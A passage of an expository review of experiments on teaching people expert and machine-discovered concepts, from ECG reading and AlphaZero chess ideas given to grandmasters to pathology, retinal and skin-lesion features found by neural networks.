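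Searching carefully for features before considering a diagnosis can make students less accurate. In an experiment from 2000 that Ark describes, psychology students who had to list every feature of an ECG before considering a diagnosis got 49% right. Students who could start from a list of possible diagnoses, with a warning not to "jump the gun", got 62%. The first group listed an average of 1.7 irrelevant features per trace, compared with about 1 for the second. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* reports that students reading X-rays also did better if they made a diagnosis first and identified the features afterwards.

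In the first of Ark's experiments on combining the two methods, carried out with Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva, 48 psychology students learned ten diagnoses. For each one they received a list of features and four example traces. The groups then received different advice on how to use this knowledge:

| Advice | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Identify all the features first | 42% |
| Trust resemblance to earlier traces | 41% |
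| Do both | 56% |
| Identify the features, knowing that some traces had appeared in training | 53% |

Everyone had the same initial training, so extra ECG training can't explain the difference. There was no delayed test. The result left open whether combining the methods helped students or the first two kinds of advice held them back by restricting what they would naturally do.

Ark's next experiment addressed both problems, and Ark, Brooks and Eva published a study of the same design in 2007. Another 48 students learned eight diagnoses. Half were told to combine features and resemblance, while the others used whatever strategy came naturally. Those who received the advice got 71% right, compared with 61% for the others, and scores had not changed significantly a week later.

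Half the students had also learned by comparing easily confused diagnoses side by side, rather than studying them one at a time. They too scored 71%, against 61% for the other half. Students who had both the comparisons and the advice scored 78%, and those who had neither scored 57%. Learning by comparison took about ten minutes longer than the usual half-hour or so, which might account for part of its benefit. Each of the four groups had only about a dozen students.

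These results suggest that people don't automatically make the best use of what they have learned, and that a sentence or two of advice can help. From the advice "New ECGs often look like ECGs that have been seen before", students learn that their sense of familiarity is worth using, though they learn nothing about the heart. The results don't show whether examples teach more than descriptions, because all the students had both.

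### Practice with hundreds of images

If resemblance to earlier cases is so useful, a student could learn by seeing far more cases. The psychologist Philip Kellman and his colleagues have built this kind of practice into software called perceptual and adaptive learning modules. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes the modules as not relying on explicit instruction.

In a typical module, the student sees an image, such as an ECG, and chooses a diagnosis from a list. The software immediately shows whether the answer was right and gives the correct one. It also records how long the student took, because a doctor who needs two minutes to recognize a pattern has not mastered it. Another example of that diagnosis appears soon if she was wrong or slow, and later if she was right and fast. Once she has answered correctly and quickly several times, the software stops showing that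 diagnosis and uses the remaining time for those she still finds hard.

Students can't succeed by memorizing the answer to each picture, because the images keep changing. The module in *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*, by Krasne, Stevens and colleagues, has 415 different ECGs for practice. Another 30 appear in each of the tests given before training, immediately afterwards and after a delay.

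According to *ECG PALM Training*, a company's page about this module, students' fluency, meaning correct answers given within 15 seconds, roughly doubled. Final-year medical students who had completed the module a year earlier also did significantly better on unseen ECGs than those who had not. A year is much longer than the delay in most of the other trials, but the untrained students got no equivalent extra practice, so the comparison doesn't show that the module was better than an equally long lesson. Sally Krasne also led work on a module for recognizing skin diseases under the microscope, and *Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology* (2025) reports that students' improvement with that module also lasted a year.

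Other trials have similar gaps. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022), 39 Finnish medical students were given modules before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. Their accuracy increased, but the course alone would probably have improved it. The January 2026 review found excellent results in every relevant study of these modules it gathered. According to the review, people can learn to recognize patterns without putting the reasons into words, but they learn more effectively when they do. To find out how much explanation helps, researchers would need to compare practice alone with the same amount of time divided between practice and explanation.

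Practice may also change how things look to the learner. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) trained psychology students on ten types of skin lesion, from warts to melanomas. In each of 500 trials, the students saw two images and had to pick the one that matched a name. They then saw the correct names of both. Before and after training, they rated how similar pairs of lesions looked.

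Jacoby and Kellman conclude that training changed how similar the lesions looked to participants. Quine argued that learning from examples depends on a sense of which cases are alike. If practice can change that sense, a learner need not share the teacher's from the start, which would be encouraging for anyone trying to learn a machine's concept. The experiment is less useful for judging how well practice works, because it had no untrained group and the researchers excluded three people whose diagnoses had not improved enough, along with 15 who failed attention checks. Training took place over two sessions two days apart, and the final test came at the end of the second.

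### What a language model noticed in expert tutors

The chick sexers' rule came from psychologists who watched an expert. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the observer, and the skill was responding to a child's mistake in mathematics. For example, a pupil says 6 times 9 plus 2 is 99, and the tutor has to decide what to write next.

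Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into three steps for handling such mistakes. They had also collected experts' replies to hundreds of real mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, with both expert and novice replies, and asked it to extract how the experts thought. The model wrote its own eight-step guidance. It also wrote two other versions, one without seeing any conversations and one limited to three steps.

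The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and assigned them at random to one of these four sets of guidance or to none. After excluding those who failed to follow instructions or pay attention, they had 456 participants. Each saw three worked examples and wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake:

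| Guidance | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| Model, without conversations | 0.48 |
| Model, with conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Model, with conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

With the best guidance, novices scored about as well as the experts, and about half a point higher than with the experts' own explanation. The model could write this guidance without the experts' explanations, as long as it had examples of their work and no fixed number of steps.

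The model's steps seem to have helped more than the experts' because they put encouragement where a beginner would use it. Most of their advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The model's second step was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". Cho and colleagues see the result as confirmation of Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but the experts had put this piece of knowledge into words. They listed encouraging the student as one of ten options under a broader heading.

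The scores are also a limited measure of teaching. When experienced tutors rated a sample of replies written by people and models, their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54). No child read the novices' replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped a pupil learn. The sets of guidance differed in length, so reading times may have differed too, and nobody tested the novices later to see whether they remembered what they had learned.

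## Experiments on teaching people what chess engines know

Beginners can learn to sex chicks or read ECGs because somebody already has the skill. Chess programs have long played better than any human. If one of them uses an idea that no player has, there is no expert to interview, so a teacher first has to find the idea inside the program. Schut and colleagues searched for such ideas in AlphaZero and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters through puzzles, without explanations.

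### Finding a concept that nobody has named

To choose a move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and picks one line of play. Schut and colleagues compared this line with worse ones from the same tree and looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one, and T the number of moves compared. The concept is the list of numbers v that solves this problem:

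minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero. The calculation also needs a condition such as a minimum margin, because otherwise a v containing only zeros would satisfy every inequality.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The chosen line gives (4, 2, 1) and then (5, 2, 0), while the worse line gives (4, 2, 3) and then (3, 2, 2). The direction (1, 0, −1) fits because the chosen line scores 3 and 5, while the worse line scores 1 and 1. The direction (0, 0, −1) also fits, with scores of −1 and 0 against −3 and −2. Its absolute values add up to 1 instead of 2, so the method ranks it above (1, 0, −1).

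Many directions fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. They skipped lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between those might be arbitrary. They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This was meant to pick out ideas that the program learned late in training.

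An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), checked the method on ideas that players already have names for. Given labelled positions, the method found directions that satisfied the inequalities in 99% of unseen cases for the pieces on the board, and in 92% for a set of strategic themes. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along one of the strategic directions, the program solved more puzzles on that theme, so the directions affect how it plays. This is good evidence for the method, but weaker evidence about directions that nobody can label.

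### Two filters

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or worked in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them first for teachability, by testing whether another program could learn the concept each one represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest.

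For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that had studied a concept's positions improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Filtering the candidate concepts by this test removed 97.6% of them.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one layer, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' along 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. For each concept, the researchers then tried to rebuild v from the k most important directions in each collection:

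novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Neither filter used human participants. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, so it might learn from positions that mean nothing to a human, as Milli and colleagues' networks did when they trained together. The novelty score depends on what appears in human games, but players may know ideas that rarely appear there. The filters produced promising candidates for machine-only concepts, but only a test with people could show whether they lacked these concepts and could learn them.

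### Thirteen concepts and four grandmasters

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Schut and colleagues thank them by name but don't say who got which score. In the first phase, each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Each puzzle was a position where the right answer was AlphaZero's move. In the second phase, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

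The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to come before or after the lesson. They never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each grandmaster received different concepts so that the study could cover 13.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

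Schut and colleagues report an average rise of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, and no combination of eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average has a standard error below about 0.32. The rise is therefore at most a little over two and a half standard errors, which is some evidence of improvement but much weaker evidence than the published error would give. Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so a single lucky or unlucky choice could turn a tie into a rise or a fall.

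The scores may also understate how much the grandmasters learned. After the lesson, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suggest that they were overthinking or fell back on old habits.

In one unsuccessful case, the concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster considered the right pawn move but rejected it because the opponent could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero had calculated further and evaluated the rook as badly placed after that reply.

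### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White seems to have wasted a move.

The difference is that the black pawn no longer protects the king as well. In one continuation, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. White does so despite losing material, since players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop at six together. If the pawn were still on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose.

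Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White moves the queen to d2, which stops a black knight from advancing and prepares to push a pawn in front of White's king, a move players normally avoid.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the position of a player's own pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves. They accept that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero treats them as one concept. When they compared the concept's direction with those of familiar concepts, the main links were with space (roughly, the area of the board a side controls) and with recapturing pieces, but a player couldn't work out from either link when to move a bishop to g5.

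The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. After seeing the answer to the bishop puzzle, the player explained it well in ordinary chess language. The bishop move provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, where the pawn becomes a target for White's pawns. The researchers had more trouble explaining what connected this move to those in the other puzzles.

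The cause of this trouble is unclear. The concept may have no short description, or the direction may mix several ideas that occur together in AlphaZero. People may also not have looked at the positions for long enough. For comparison, expert chick sexers had worked for decades before two psychologists wrote down the shape of the bead.

### Other reasons for a better score

The grandmasters may have learned only to expect odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players at this level because they look for surprising moves all the time. Still, the experiment can't show whether the grandmasters learned the 13 concepts or just AlphaZero's general style.

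When the student was a program, the researchers trained some copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The experiment with grandmasters had no such comparison. If four other grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and improved as much, the concepts would explain little of the improvement.

Another difficulty is that the study treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so a player could get better at predicting AlphaZero without getting better at beating people. Schut and colleagues report that in one puzzle AlphaZero forced an immediate draw in an endgame that was drawn anyway. The grandmaster called this "Practically definitely a wrong move", because a human opponent might still have made a mistake. Another position had so many reasonable moves that the researchers counted it as a failure of their selection method.

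The study also had no group that learned from explanations, so it did not test whether a good explanation would have worked. The players still used language while learning. They knew the vocabulary of chess, read AlphaZero's continuations in notation and wrote down their thoughts. The results suggest that solved examples may be enough for extremely strong players to learn something from AlphaZero.

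### An engine's plan in words

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested explanations of an engine's moves. They call the task of writing these explanations chess strategy verbalization. They used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to find the best move in a position and the best answers to three likely replies. OpenAI's language model o3 then turned these moves into a short plan in English.

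Thirty university students tried 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. Each student did ten without help, ten with the book's solutions and ten with the plans written by o3. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by converting Stockfish's evaluation of the final position into a chance of winning. If a student handled one of the opponent's replies badly, that reply determined the score.

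The students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book's solutions and 0.513 with the model's plans. Perfect play would have scored 0.722, so the book's solutions closed about 33% of the gap and the model's plans about 27%. When Cui and colleagues counted only the opponent's best reply, students did better with the model's plans (0.604) than with the book's solutions (0.573). The model's plans conveyed the expected line well but were less useful when the opponent played something else.

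The descriptions didn't help more, even though they usually named the first move. Students still had to work out what to do next, and the model made mistakes. In one plan it called a knight a pawn, which can confuse someone trying to follow it.

The descriptions stayed on the screen while the students played, and no unaided test followed. The scores therefore measure how well students can follow guidance, not how much they remember. The puzzles also used standard tactics such as knight forks. The experiment shows that words can convey part of an engine's plan for one position, but it does not show that they can teach a concept that applies to many.

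Cui and colleagues also ran 100 other puzzles with language models as the players. Sometimes the model received only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", and had to work out how they applied to the position. The names didn't help o3, which scored 0.622 without them and 0.611 with them, a difference within its normal variation. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 0.195 to 0.320. When o3 received full plans based on Stockfish's moves, it scored 0.813, against an optimum of 0.877.

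### Concepts written as small programs

A plan for one position may contain nothing a player can reuse in the next. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) looked for reusable descriptions, called motifs. Each motif is a small computer program that examines a position and returns true or false. A language model proposes a motif, and the system checks it on 200,000 positions, half of them good for the player to move and half bad. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. The system keeps a motif if these two percentages differ by more than one percentage point, unless the motif overlaps heavily with a better one.

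To explain why one move is better than another, the system selects motifs that tend to be true in the positions that follow the better move and false in those that follow the worse one. A language model then puts these motifs into sentences.

The researchers tested motifs on positions that the models had not seen. For each of 100 decisions from master games, they used eight positions that followed the better move, eight that followed the worse one and eight near misses. A near miss starts with the better move but then loses the advantage, so it looks much like a good position. Near misses expose superficial motifs such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate the first two groups by chance. A motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

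When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for explanations directly, it averaged 0.031. With the motifs it had discovered, it averaged 0.296, the best result among eight models but still below the average of about 0.35 expected from tossing a coin for every position. Real motifs can do worse than a coin because they treat similar positions alike, so they often get all eight near misses wrong. Press and Golubev also scored plans written with a version of Cui and colleagues' method, which averaged 0.024. This suggests that the plans contained few general ideas, though they may still be good advice for the positions they were written for.

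Most of the motifs, such as having more material or both bishops, would be familiar to any club player, but a few are odder. One requires a two-point lead when counting only the pieces on the 16 central squares. A player could learn that rule from a single sentence. Another requires that the share of legal moves that might lose the moving piece be at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. This rule is also easy to state, but someone would have to check dozens of moves to apply it once, so a rule with a short description can still be too laborious to use during a game.

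These motifs came from language models that proposed rules and checked them against Stockfish's evaluations, not from Stockfish's internals. Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's own reasoning. They also applied the method to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three properties that held after it but not after three alternatives. These properties describe what the move achieved, but the researchers didn't test whether they would help a Go player recognize the next occasion for such a move.

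Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations of why one position was better, one based on motifs and one that the same model had written directly. The players preferred the motif-based explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no overall preference.

Even a clear preference would not show that players could apply an explanation, because they never had to use one to choose a move or judge a new position. They already knew a great deal about chess, so they could favour whichever explanation agreed with what they knew, even if they might have learned more from a less appealing one. The circuit trial had already shown that highly rated explanations may not help learners. To find out whether players learn anything from a motif, the researchers could have shown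 it to them, taken it away, and asked them to sort new positions and near misses.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested people after taking the explanations away. They taught two common tactics: forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. Online workers who knew the rules of chess practised on up to ten puzzles. Whenever someone made a mistake, the program recommended the right move.

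One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which told them nothing they didn't know. A third group saw a usable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers had written all of these by hand. Everyone then tried up to five new puzzles without help, and each attempt received a score for speed and accuracy:

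score = 1/√(moves × seconds)

Every puzzle required two correct moves, so a player who found both in 30 seconds without a mistake would score 1/√60, or 0.129, and one who took 48 seconds would score 0.102. The group with usable explanations averaged 0.129, the group with empty explanations averaged 0.102, and the group without explanations averaged 0.110. Only the difference between usable and empty explanations was statistically significant.

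The participants seemed not to notice this difference. Those who received usable explanations were no more satisfied than the others and didn't rate the explanations as more informative. The group with empty explanations had the highest average score during practice, but its score fell by about a fifth in the unaided test. A survey, or a test taken with the program's help, would not have shown the benefit of the usable explanations.

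The result is less secure because Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts from the analysis. These were attempts that people didn't finish, that took over five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes. Some were probably careless, but others may have come from people who had tried and failed to learn. Everyone had also read a page about forks and pins before starting. The trial suggests that adding a relevant sentence to practice can help when the concepts are familiar. The empty explanations were a useful control because they gave people something to read without teaching them anything.

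### The same concepts, taught in different ways

Schut and colleagues tested machine-only concepts without explaining them, and the explanations that Cui and colleagues and Shymanski and colleagues tested did not cover such concepts. To compare the methods, an experimenter would have to teach the same machine-only concepts in words, through puzzles, and through both.

An experiment could give each player four concepts that have passed the filters for teachability and novelty. She learns one from a written explanation, one from solved puzzles and one from both, with equal time for each, and gets no lesson on the fourth. The pairing of concepts with methods varies between players, so that every concept is taught in every way. Everyone takes a test before the lessons, and the experimenter drops any concept that most players can already use.

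Testing the player on an untaught concept would help with the main weakness of the grandmaster study. By the final test, she has seen many of AlphaZero's strange moves from the other three concepts. If her score on the untaught concept rises as much as her scores on those three, she has probably learned to expect strange moves rather than the concepts themselves. Lessons about one concept might also help with another, so a separate group with no lessons would be useful.

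Writing the explanations would be the hardest part. An experienced coach could study dozens of positions for each concept and look for what they share. A language model could try the same, perhaps with access to the engine's activations. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to the internal layers of a chess network. The combined model plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves. They judged the explanations by how well the model played and solved puzzles, and by how coherent other language models rated its prose. These criteria don't measure what a reader learns. The experimenter would therefore need to test several explanations on other players and keep the best, because a poor result might otherwise only reflect poor writing.

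In the final test, the players would see new positions without the explanations or the solved puzzles. Some of these positions should be near misses like Press and Golubev's, where the surprising move is a mistake, so that players who have only learned to pick surprising moves would get them wrong. The experimenter could score each move by its quality and by whether it matches AlphaZero's, and repeat the test a few weeks later.

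Comparing teaching in words with teaching by puzzles would take far more than four players. Suppose that people taught in words solve 35% of the new puzzles and people taught with puzzles solve 47%, as the grandmasters did. An experimenter would need about 260 answers for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With eight test puzzles per concept, that means at least 33 players, and probably more, because one player's answers tend to resemble each other. There are about 1,900 grandmasters, so an experimenter might be able to recruit enough of them. Weaker players would be easier to find, but they may not be ready to learn AlphaZero's concepts by any method.

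If players did best with both methods, the explanation probably helped them see what to look for in the puzzles. If they learned more from puzzles than from an explanation, a better explanation might still reverse the result. If they learned well from an explanation, the result would be more decisive, because one explanation that works is enough to show that a concept can be explained.

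## Experiments on teaching machine discoveries outside chess

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's solutions without anyone telling them what the solutions had in common. Researchers who have tried to teach people other machines' discoveries have usually found a description of the discovery first. Much of this work uses medical images, where a doctor can look at the same picture the network was given.

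### Tumour cells next to fat

Pathologists examine slices of a tumour under a microscope to judge how dangerous it is. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues used 3,652 cases to train a neural network to predict patients' survival from such slices, without telling it what to look for. On new patients, its risk scores improved on predictions from nine standard items, such as the patient's age and how far the cancer had spread. Those items explained only 18% of the variation in the scores, so the network was mostly using other information.

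To find out what, the researchers cut the slides into small squares and used a second network to sort them into 200 groups by appearance. One group had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest average was 0.97. Pathologists who saw typical squares from this group, and knew nothing else about it, described small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named the pattern the tumour adipose feature, because adipose tissue is fat.

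Five members of the team, two of them specialists in tissue pathology, then learned to recognize it. They studied 50 examples, half of them the most typical and half chosen at random, then judged 50 more squares and saw the computer's answers afterwards. The final test had 200 new squares, 100 of them from the computer's group. The two pathologists agreed with the computer on 87% and 90.5% of the 200 squares, and their three colleagues on 90%, 93% and 95.5%. Nobody took the test before the lesson, and the team already had a description of the pattern, so the scores don't show how much the examples added to that description.

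The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the squares, more often than either agreed with the computer. One differed from the computer on 26 squares and the other on 19, but they differed from each other on only 13, so they must have both disagreed with the computer on the same 16. They had apparently learned a shared concept slightly different from the computer's.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether the feature was useful to doctors at another hospital. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied and discussed the published examples, then practised on some of their own hospital's cases until their classifications agreed. Without knowing who had survived, they graded the feature in slides from 258 patients as absent, present in one place, present in several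 places or widespread.

They gave the same grade in 72% of cases, and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%. Because most patients didn't have a widespread feature, two people could agree fairly often by luck. A standard measure called kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here κ was 0.69, and chance alone would have produced agreement in about 68% of cases. Earlier studies found κ values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for a sign that pathologists already use, the spread of tumour cells into blood or lymph vessels.

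Patients in whom the feature was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after adjusting for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no detectable difference. The test did not use the network, so the result shows that the pathologists had learned something useful, though not necessarily the network's exact concept. Wulczyn and Liu (2023), in *Learning from deep learning*, called this the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

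Pathologists in Germany had already noticed a pattern similar to the tumour adipose feature during routine diagnosis, and described it in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (2021). Their definition is narrower because the tumour cells must touch the fat, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two patterns using squares that Wulczyn and colleagues had published. All 25 of the most typical examples of the tumour adipose feature met the German definition, as did 117 of 175 examples overall. None of the 125 squares from outside the computer's group did. Some squares in the group contained inflammation or nerve tissue that only resembled cancer, which may explain some of the disagreements between the two pathologists and the computer.

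Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 cancers that did not meet the German definition. About a third had the tumour adipose feature, but the patients with it did not have significantly worse survival than the others. The direct contact may therefore be what matters. If so, the pathologists' definition predicts survival better than the computer's group does.

### Looking at an eye, and around a mole

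Ophthalmologists don't learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, because they can look at the patient. A network that Poplin and colleagues trained on nearly 1.8 million images in 2018 could tell them apart. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that the network scored 0.97 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

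Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network and used software to visualize what affected its answers. The pictures were too vague to show exactly what the network had learned, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. Men's retinal blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker in men.

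The researchers taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief training session. Before the session, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without training in ophthalmology. Afterwards, their scores improved by 2.63 standard deviations. The study only compared scores before and after the lesson, so it can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of practice. "Longer" and "darker" are matters of degree, so a learner probably needs to see some retinas from each sex before these descriptions help much.

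The five differences may be only part of what networks use. Another team had measured about 40 properties of retinal photographs and combined the useful ones, but identified the person's sex correctly in only 77.9% of cases. The best networks were much more accurate. The 2025 study applied the approach to people with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, to look for differences in how the disease appears in men and women.

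Teaching people where to look can be easier than teaching them a difference of degree. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that sorted pigmented skin lesions into seven types. The network was better than people at recognizing actinic keratoses, scaly patches caused by years of sun exposure that can become cancerous. The researchers mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the network and found that the skin around the lesion mattered more for this diagnosis than for others. They concluded that the network was using sun damage in that skin, which people tend to ignore because they concentrate on the lesion.

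The researchers taught fourth-year medical students to pay attention to this damage. The 189 students in the analysis correctly identified 32.5% of actinic keratoses before the lesson and 47.3% afterwards. Six of the 25 test images showed actinic keratoses, so this gain accounts for nearly all of the rise in the students' overall score, from 55.2% to 59.1%. They did about as well as before on the other lesions, which suggests they hadn't started mistaking more of those for keratoses. The study had no untaught group, so some of the gain could have come from taking the test twice.

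Doctors already knew that sun damage causes actinic keratoses, but the idea of looking for this damage in the background of an image came from the network. Another part of the study suggests that similar images are not always enough to convey what a network has detected. When 302 people, most of them dermatologists, could compare a lesion with similar images selected by the network, their diagnoses did not improve. They took about 16 seconds per case to use these images, and tended to ignore them over time. Seeing the network's estimated probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Both aids were meant for the case at hand, and the researchers did not test what people had learned from them.

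### Faces first, names second

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan had ordinary people put into words what a neural network had learned. They trained the network to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

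To find out what in the face mattered, the researchers used a second network to generate realistic faces and alter them so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. People who compared pairs of these faces noticed, among other things, that some looked better groomed. Other people then rated real mugshots for grooming. The ratings helped to predict judges' decisions, and better-groomed defendants were less likely to go to jail. When the researchers looked for a difference that grooming didn't explain, people noticed that some faces were fuller, which also went with a lower chance of jail.

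Examples were necessary here because nobody knew what to describe. Once some people found the words, others could apply them to new photographs without seeing the altered pairs. "Well groomed" was a familiar phrase, but Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither the public nor experts knew how much grooming mattered to judges. The network learned from judges' decisions, so these features are some evidence of how judges respond to faces, but not of which defendants are dangerous.

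### When a rule teaches more than the data

Some programs produce their discoveries as written rules, so nobody has to work out how to describe them. Experiments can then test whether people learn more from the rules than from the examples the programs learned from, as Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires.

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using a program that learns rules in formal logic. They chose relational concepts, in which whether two things are related can depend on a third. The word "grandparent" works this way:

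X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y

Someone who sees only that Ann goes with Carl, and Dora with Finn, may not think to look for the person in between. In the main experiment, people couldn't work out an unfamiliar relation of this kind from examples, but they could apply the program's definition correctly. The opposite happened with the striped discs, where people learned from practice and a correct sentence made no difference.

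The 2020 experiment with simple games showed that a correct rule can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues say a rule falls outside the "cognitive window" if following it takes more effort than solving the problem without it. In a 2023 trial by the same group, novices learning a method for sorting lists did better when they learned simpler concepts first.

In these studies, researchers prepared templates by hand to turn the program's rules into a readable form. The circuit trial of 2025 tested whether language models could do this instead. Ai and colleagues used a logic program to learn a strategy for finding one faulty part in an electrical circuit. Two language models specialized for computer code described the program in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions.

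The strategy was to choose the test that would split the possible faults as evenly as possible. If a test splits them into shares p and 1 − p, it provides this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one suspect from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. People scored points based on how informative their chosen test was compared with the best one available.

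Everyone practised on circuits with visual feedback. In addition, 62 people read the language models' explanations, 42 read brief ones by experts, and 40 had no explanation. All of them then tried new circuits, a similar problem about blocked water pipes, and a search for a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

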